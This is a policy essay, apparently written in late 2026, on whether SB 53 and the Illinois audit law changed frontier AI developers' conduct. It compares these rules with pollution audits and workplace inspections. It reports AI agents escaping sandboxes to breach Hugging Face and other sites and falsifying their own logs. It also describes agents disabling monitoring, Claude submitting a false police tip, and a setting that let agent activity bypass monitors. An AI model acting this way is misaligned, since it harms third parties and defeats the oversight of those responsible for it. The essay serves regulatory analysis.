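Developers probably weakened their commitments partly because their models became more capable. A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company while the danger is far off, but by early 2026 the danger was no longer far off. Anthropic held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June because of what they could do in cyberattacks. Companies had the strongest reason to drop a promise to pause when it looked likely to bind them, and Anthropic cited competition, not regulation,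 as its reason for doing so. EU rules were also arriving in this period, so even changes caused by regulation may not be due to California's law.

SB 53 may still have weakened some promises by giving companies' lawyers a reason to remove them, and Anthropic's choice to keep its detailed commitments in a voluntary document is consistent with this. But if this effect were strong, the share of changes that weakened a commitment should have risen after January 2026, and it fell slightly.

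Researchers used size cut-offs to isolate the effect of the drinking-water reports, but frontier AI has no comparable cut-offs. Twelve companies had frameworks, and five of them never published a second version. The leading American developers all became subject to SB 53 on the same day.

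## Did developers' conduct change?

In 2026, some developers changed how they test models, but no public evidence shows that a reporting duty made any of them run an extra test, delay a release or tighten security. The visible changes came after AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Months earlier, a watchdog accused OpenAI and Google of releasing models in breach of their own frameworks, and both companies defended their releases.

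### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level but could not rule this out, so it was "activating the associated safeguards".

Some of those safeguards were visible. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automatic monitors to send suspicious traffic to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited advanced abilities to trusted users.

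These measures protect against people who misuse the model. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework also requires safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, the release was illegal, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

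OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said the framework was meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had shown no such autonomy in the company's tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

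This reply has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI explained the condition in the document that accompanied the release instead of amending the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin made this complaint, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the original wording clear. Second, OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect ones. It accepted reassuring results from those tests, even though it had taken the cautious view on hacking when it couldn't rule out dangerous ability.

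No one has proven that the release was a violation. OpenAI did not publish its separate compliance document until 28 May, so the Preparedness Framework probably bound the company in February. To find a violation, a court would have to interpret a passage that OpenAI wrote for its own engineers, and no court has done so. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release has become public.

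SB 53 allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, whereas before 2026 it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. But OpenAI did not withdraw the model or announce any new safeguard in response. The safeguards it did add came from a framework it had adopted before SB 53 existed, so it might well have added them without the law.

### Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think

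A week later Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, whose organisation also brought this complaint, says Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

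The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google had published those in November 2025, in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed "that the model was safe to launch".

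Seven days after upgrading Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher concludes that the public had probably been using an unannounced model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the previous model.

Google may have kept its framework's promise to evaluate the model. If its second answer is accurate, it did so before the launch. The duty to publish comes from SB 53, which requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. If the upgraded Deep Think was such a model, the report was due on 12 February and Google published it a week late. If Deep Think was only a better way of running Gemini 3 Pro, perhaps no new report was due.

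The higher score doesn't show which of these is true, because a model can do better on puzzles when it has more time to think. But the framework's test is a material increase in performance, whatever the cause, and a gain of 53 percentage points almost certainly meets it. Google's statement that the model was safe to launch includes no test results for outsiders to check.

In both disputes the company decided whether its own rule applied, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions to enforce the law. Both cases became public because a small watchdog compared the published documents line by line.

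### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

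Three of the four items in the statutory definition of a critical safety incident support Snow, because they require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models, but no one reported an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

That leaves the only kind of incident that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local also described the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. In the statute as AGORA reproduces it, the exclusion for tests appears only in the item on deception and covers only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could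 hack, so the exclusion probably did not apply.

Evidence of deception appeared in late August, after Snow had spoken. An independent report by METR and the safety research group Redwood Research found that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Under the statute, deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test endangers nobody's life. A lawyer for the state could answer that models able to attack another company and falsify the records of the attack have shown the abilities that a catastrophe would require.

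The breach was probably not reportable when Snow spoke, but it may have become arguably reportable three weeks later. Even the Assembly's briefing for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omitted deception and summarised reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

A duty to report would not have made much difference to the timing in this case, because OpenAI announced the attack eight days after it ended on 13 July, and SB 53 allows 15 days. The lack of such a duty mattered more for other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

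### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". The company said it was strengthening its controls on AI agents, testing them in more isolated environments, and spending significantly more on the ability to step in when a model misbehaves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

In August OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was ready. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

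OpenAI's pause is the best public example of a developer slowing down for safety as a framework is supposed to make it do. A test result crossed the company's danger threshold, and some work stopped. But OpenAI had set its thresholds voluntarily, and the result came within weeks of a highly embarrassing failure. Either the voluntary policy or the embarrassment could explain the pause without SB 53.

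On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models act against their instructions. Reuters reports that the company promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". The framework goes much further than SB 53, which requires developers to report only events of proven and extreme significance. It is also voluntary, so OpenAI can change it at any time.

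Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has acted on it. In early October the company reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This disclosure shows that the company was telling people more and that its controls still had serious gaps.

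Outsiders know much less about how OpenAI behaved than about how its models behaved. At the company's request, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Their access covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, Mission Local reports. The claim that OpenAI tightened its controls therefore relies on the company's own account.

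Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement. By 30 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to the Assembly's briefing.

Anthropic followed with a wider review on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not have been reportable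 under SB 53.

Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a clear change in how a developer tests its models, and it has a significant downside, because models without live internet access are easier to contain but harder to test realistically. They may also recognise more easily that they are being tested, which would make the results less trustworthy.

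### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the fullest account of the complaint. California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents access other people's systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number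 of people.

None of the published accounts of the lawsuit mentions a claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a violation of SB 53 could perhaps still be part of the case. But the state would have struggled to rely on SB 53's incident rules, because its own emergency office had said publicly that the breach was not reportable.

The complaint does attack what OpenAI told the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, despite assuring people that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. A company that publicly describes its safety process can therefore face a claim under ordinary consumer law if the description is false. Process reporting can thus have consequences even where SB 53 does not apply, although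 the risk of such claims could also lead companies to disclose less about their processes.

The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the two would owe about $400,000 in total, but it could count far more, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Finally, it wants a court order to change how the company tests its models, which would affect the company's conduct more directly than a fine.

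OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure framework, and said the company would keep working constructively with the Attorney General.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint, quoted in Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of the claims, and a judge may find that an old nuisance law is a poor fit for this kind of harm.

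### What has the emergency office received?

California's Office of Emergency Services has not said how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to it. The first anonymised summaries are not due until 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, so nobody outside government can yet tell how many reports it has received, if any. Nor can they tell how many confidential summaries of risk from internal use it has received.

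The little that officials have said suggests that SB 53 covers few developers. At the August hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the companies' models met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The Attorney General learned much more by asking. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Most were presumably minor, but a regulator needs to see such incidents to know whether a developer's containment is getting better or worse, and SB 53 requires reports on almost none of them.

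SB 53's supporters had hoped the state would learn from compulsory reports which rules it needed, but the public evidence on incidents came from the victim, the companies' voluntary statements and outside researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting and have the state set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

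### A reporting duty or a harmful event?

The order of events suggests that harm did more than the law to change what developers did.

| Change | Date in 2026 | What came before it | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | A High rating under OpenAI's own framework | Yes, so far as the framework promised them |
| Anthropic reviews its past cybersecurity tests | By 30 July | OpenAI's announcement of the breach | No |
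| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | August | The breach, and Astra reaching a danger threshold | Only if OpenAI's framework promised a pause |
| OpenAI publishes its disclosure framework | 16 September | The breach and weeks of criticism | No |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in evaluations | Announced 9 October | Claude's actions on real websites | No |

The first change is the only one that preceded the breach, and it is also the one most likely to have happened anyway. The timing alone can't show exactly which pressure produced the others, because several arrived together:

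- Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet once it knew its models were responsible.
- Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and members of Congress wanted records too.
- More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development.
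- The models had become much better at hacking, so the old test environments were no longer safe even for a company that cared only about its own systems.
- OpenAI had a commercial interest in looking responsible, and perhaps in stricter rules for everyone.

The last of these came up when OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request, which would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might protect established companies from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

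Bonta's subpoena and lawsuit came after OpenAI's disclosure framework and its pause on Astra, so they can't have caused either, though the prospect of an investigation could have.

This evidence does not prove that SB 53 had no effect on conduct. Companies rarely announce that legal advice led them to test a model for longer, and the law's influence might be visible only in internal meetings. If the law had caused at least one such change at each of five developers, and each developer independently had a 20 per cent chance of its change becoming public, there would still be a 33 per cent chance that none became public. Someone who began with even odds that the law had this effect should lower the probability to about 25 per cent after hearing of no such changes.

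## Can audits and penalties make process reports count?

Audits can make companies' reports more truthful and their conduct safer if the companies don't control their auditors and bad findings have consequences. In an experiment in India, a regulator stopped letting factories choose and pay their pollution auditors and began checking the auditors' work. False reports fell by 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. Audits of frontier AI developers will be weaker at first, because Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, California and New York require no audit, and American fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a model.

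### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The High Court, which created the scheme, tried to keep auditors honest by requiring them to renew their certificates every two years, barring them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowing certificates to be withdrawn for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200, which is less than it costs to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably took none.

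Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They randomly picked half the plants and changed four things for them:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
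- A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of these readings were only just below it, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. The new arrangement cut the share of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, a modest improvement. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

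Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system's problem was its incentives more than its auditors' character. Because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, their experiment can't show which mattered most, but other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

### Random workplace inspections

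California's workplace safety agency randomly picked firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms the agency had not picked. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 18 per cent for the fall in injuries. The inspected firms were no more likely to lose jobs or sales, or to close.

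The researchers counted injuries through workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make an inspection look as if it caused injuries. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) added that the effect lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied. He thought firms might have fixed the problems an inspector found, learned something from the inspector, or paid more attention to safety. RAND's study of written safety programmes in the same state found no benefit from citing employers for a missing document alone, so the benefit here probably came from inspectors looking at the workplace itself.

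A US Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence "moderate". The inspection agency picked firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which firms it had picked from, so they had to find their own comparison group. The study also covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees. It measured how an inspection affects the inspected firm, but could not show how much the threat of inspection changes other firms.

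### What an auditor would check in Illinois

According to the National Law Review, the Illinois act is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, and both safety advocates and industry supported it. The federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 would also require independent audits.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the audit covers the section on frameworks, reports and false statements. An auditor should therefore look for broken promises and misleading claims as well as missing documents. The auditor must also assess whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real power.

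The act covers incident reporting in a different section, so the auditor has no explicit duty to check whether the company reported its critical safety incidents. It also requires the company to give the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, although the Attorney General could presumably demand the full version in an investigation. The company may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes, which is reasonable for secret material but makes the auditor's work harder to check later.

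| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Can the fee depend on the findings? | Plants could shop for a favourable report | Only on their accuracy | No |
| Who repeats the auditor's work? | Nobody routinely | A separate agency, for 20 per cent of readings | Nobody |
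| What does the auditor compare? | Pollution with a legal limit | Pollution with a legal limit | The developer's conduct with its own framework and the reporting rules |

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the findings, so a developer cannot pay more for a clean report. But an auditor who reports a serious breach may still lose next year's contract, much as an honest auditor in Gujarat could lose a client.

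Random checks would also have to work differently for AI. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified one reading at each, and each reading had an independent 20 per cent chance of being checked, there would be a 4 per cent chance that none of the false readings was checked. For an auditor that did the same with three AI developers, the chance would be 51 per cent. But with so few developers, a regulator could repeat part of every audit.

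### What a more demanding audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed audits that go well beyond Illinois's. Auditors would check a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice. They would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, and choose their own measures and criteria. For the biological filter, an auditor could invent new attacks and report how many got through, even if the developer's framework promised only that somebody would test the filter.

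Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Level 2 gives them more access to non-public information and a view of risk across the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

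The paper's approach to conflicts of interest is closer to Gujarat's than to Illinois's. It recommends terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, because an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days.

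Not all the signatories endorsed every claim. Some work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from compulsory audits, which is a reason for the body that oversees auditors to be independent of them too.

### Assessors inside the company

A few assessors have already worked inside developers' offices, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls an embedded assessment. METR's assessor spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and found that changing a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity so that the monitors no longer checked it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. The assessor also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. A process report might have truthfully stated that Anthropic monitors its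 agents and that outsiders had tested the monitors, without revealing either problem.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about the models' abilities and how they monitored them. METR drew on this material for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing.

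The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach was harder. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site but spent six, because they needed to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

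#### Access, redaction and editorial control

An embedded assessor can be thorough and still tell the public very little, depending on what the company agreed to beforehand.

| Assessment | What assessors could see | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Some of the systems that monitor AI agents | A report with redactions |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models at four companies, and answers to a questionnaire | A report that did not need the companies' approval, with some omissions unmarked |
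| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Records of the agents' behaviour, but not the model itself | A report from which OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
| Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues | Whatever comparable employees can see, with reasons for any refusal | A detailed report at least every three months |

The main question about access is who decides what is relevant. If the company decides, it can leave out the system that worries it most without refusing any request. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company grant requests by default and explain each refusal.

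They suggest letting the company redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and having the assessor state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Dario Amodei has proposed similar limits. His list of permitted redactions includes commercially sensitive information, which a company could interpret broadly, so the assessor's statement matters.

Editorial control means that the assessor has the last word on everything else. A developer can fairly ask to correct errors and publish a reply. Some agreements could include an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication and disclose only that an assessment took place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but readers would then see mostly good results. A company can skew the published results in much the same way by inviting assessors only when it expects to do well.

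Developers understandably worry that a frank written assessment they commission could become evidence against them. After hackers breached the bank Capital One, a court ordered it to hand over a consultant's report on the breach. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will mostly have to bear this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass a company would give little assurance.

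Amodei has said that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to host assessors continuously, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then committed to giving assessors access like that of employees. These promises are voluntary, so both companies can withdraw them. METR's public report on the Anthropic work describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal by the company to fix a flaw. Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious concerns to a senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government.

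### Listing every changed commitment

Auditors who compare a company's conduct with its framework also need to know what earlier versions of the framework said. If a developer quietly changes its framework to require one week of outside testing for its biological filter instead of three, next year's auditor will find that it tested for one week, as promised. Zhu, who measured how often developers leave such changes out of their own accounts, writes that the auditor inherits every silent change "as the new baseline".

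He would require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires only a justification. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, but a developer can satisfy that with a general remark. "We updated our approach to external testing" is a true description of the filter change, but it doesn't reveal that the commitment was weakened. An itemised entry would read "Weakened: outside testing before release, from three weeks to one."

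Zhu's data give some support to the idea, though they cover only eight revisions. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unannounced, while the length of their accounts mattered less.

A developer could still comply with a listing duty in form only:

- It could mark every edit, including the commas, and leave readers to find the three that matter. Even in the marked-up Anthropic revision that Zhu traced in full, two of the five material changes came with no stated direction.
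- It could call a weaker commitment a clarification, or decide that the change isn't material.
- It could bundle several changes into one entry and give the whole entry the direction of the best of them.
- It could replace the document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which developers had changed the text of a file but kept the same address or version label, and two of the changes were material.

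A regulator could prevent much of this by requiring developers to show the old and new wording side by side and asking the auditor to confirm that no change is missing. The check would take little work, since the auditor needs only the two texts. The EU's AI Office could start now, because developers that sign the code must send the office each update within five business days.

### Fines and investigations

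Audits make it more likely that a state will catch a broken promise, but they don't make the penalty larger. Illinois's higher maximum for repeat violations helps a little. If an audit found ten deviations and a court treated each as a separate violation, the company could owe at most $28 million, less than the illustrative $50 million cost of two more weeks of testing. Audits will therefore put pressure on developers mainly by making embarrassing findings public.

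ZwillGen notes that penalties would have risen with the cost of computing under the vetoed SB 1047. With penalties of that kind, a fine of, for example, 10 per cent on a model that cost $1 billion to train would be $100 million, twice the cost of the delay.

The EU can impose fines on that scale and may soon have a case to test them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed breakouts by their AI agents. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking the two companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If those lawyers are right, the largest fines available anywhere would not apply to the breakouts, the AI incidents that alarmed people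 most in 2026.

#### Who will do the checking in California?

Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve others, November 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, is more hopeful. It treats the early choices as decisive, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also urges California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

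Two of the report's writers have since moved: Michael Chen to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, so their moves are not evidence that the companies influenced it. But Ball and the Carnegie writer Conrad Stosz also helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Sophie Williams, another Carnegie writer, co-wrote the paper on embedded assessments. The field is so small that the same people write the proposals, staff the regulator and join the companies. A strict ban on such moves would leave hardly anyone qualified to audit, so disclosure and waiting periods are probably the best available protection.

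### Does auditing a weak framework certify weakness?

The main objection to audits like Illinois's is that they may reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders attack its filter for three weeks and stops a day early, while another promises "appropriate" testing and tests for two days. The auditor may have to report a deviation by the first developer and could find that the second has complied. Customers who compare the two audits will trust the company that tested less, and the first developer's lawyers will advise it to promise less next year.

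An outside body could set minimum content for frameworks. New York's new office might do this through its rulemaking power. The EU's code already requires signatories, for example, to ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. But minimum requirements become outdated quickly, and companies may treat them as all they need to do. Microsoft replaced its voluntary six-monthly review with a yearly one once the law required only yearly reviews.

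Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Auditors can change their tests as fast as attackers change their methods, and a company can no longer protect itself by writing a vague framework. But this depends heavily on who chooses the auditors, because a developer that can pick its own will prefer one with relaxed standards, even if every auditor is honest.

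An auditor's judgement is also harder to check than a measurement. In Gujarat the second agency could show that an auditor was wrong, because a chimney's emissions are either above the limit or below it. Two competent, honest auditors might disagree about whether a filter that lets through 4 in every 1,000 dangerous requests is good enough, and a repeat visit would not settle it.

Measured limits and auditors' opinions work better together. An outside body could require every framework to state a measurable limit, such as a maximum failure rate for a safety filter against skilled attackers. Auditors would design the attacks and publish the failure rate, and a second team would repeat a sample of the attacks. The auditors could then add an opinion on whether the limit is strict enough. That opinion would be open to dispute, but customers could read it alongside the checked failure rate.

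## When is each kind of reporting the better tool?

Process reporting works better when nobody can measure a risk's results in time, and outcome reporting works better when somebody can measure and check them. Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk. A regulator can't wait to count biological attacks, but it can find out how often a filter fails. For a single risk, it is probably best to require a plan, a test result and a count of incidents, with enough overlap that each can expose errors in the others.

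### How alike the firms are, and what the government can measure

Coglianese and Lazer compare the three types of rule by what a government needs to know to write them well. To prescribe a technology, officials must know which method works for every firm. That is feasible only if firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. To set a performance standard, officials must be able to measure the result, or something closely tied to it, at a reasonable cost. If they can do neither, they can still require firms to plan, because firms usually know their own risks better than an inspector does.

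| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Government can measure results cheaply | Performance standard or prescribed technology | Performance standard |
| Government can't measure results cheaply | Prescribed technology | Management-based rule |

Regulators use management-based rules for the hardest cases, so these rules may be the best option available and still fail. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms won't carry out costly plans unless the regulator can force them to.

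#### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic AI risk belongs in the bottom right of the table. Officials can learn almost nothing about how dangerous a developer is from ten years without a catastrophe, so they can't measure the result directly. The leading developers are fairly alike, since they train similar models and protect them with similar filters, but they replace those models every few months. A rule that prescribed one kind of filter could be out of date within a year.

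In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese raises another problem with performance standards. Officials who ask for "safe" AI must also decide how safe is safe enough and define that in measurable terms.

Frontier AI has a big advantage over the industries that Coglianese and Lazer studied because it has very few firms. The federal workplace rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities, while only about a dozen developers have published frontier safety frameworks. The US Food and Drug Administration could inspect each fish processor just once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line the inspector had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector checked the paperwork instead. Three years after the planning rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it.

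With a dozen developers to oversee, a regulator could read every framework closely and even approve it in advance, as Canada does with fish processors' plans, though SB 53 has no approval step. Finding people with the expertise to judge the frameworks would be harder than finding time to read them. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a firm followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said it might take five more years to review all the plans.

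#### Smaller incidents

Smaller incidents, such as users getting past a filter, happen often enough to be counted, so they belong nearer the top row of the table. But a government can measure them only if the law defines them clearly and somebody checks how hard the company looks for them.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in Ruby, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and wants regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose.

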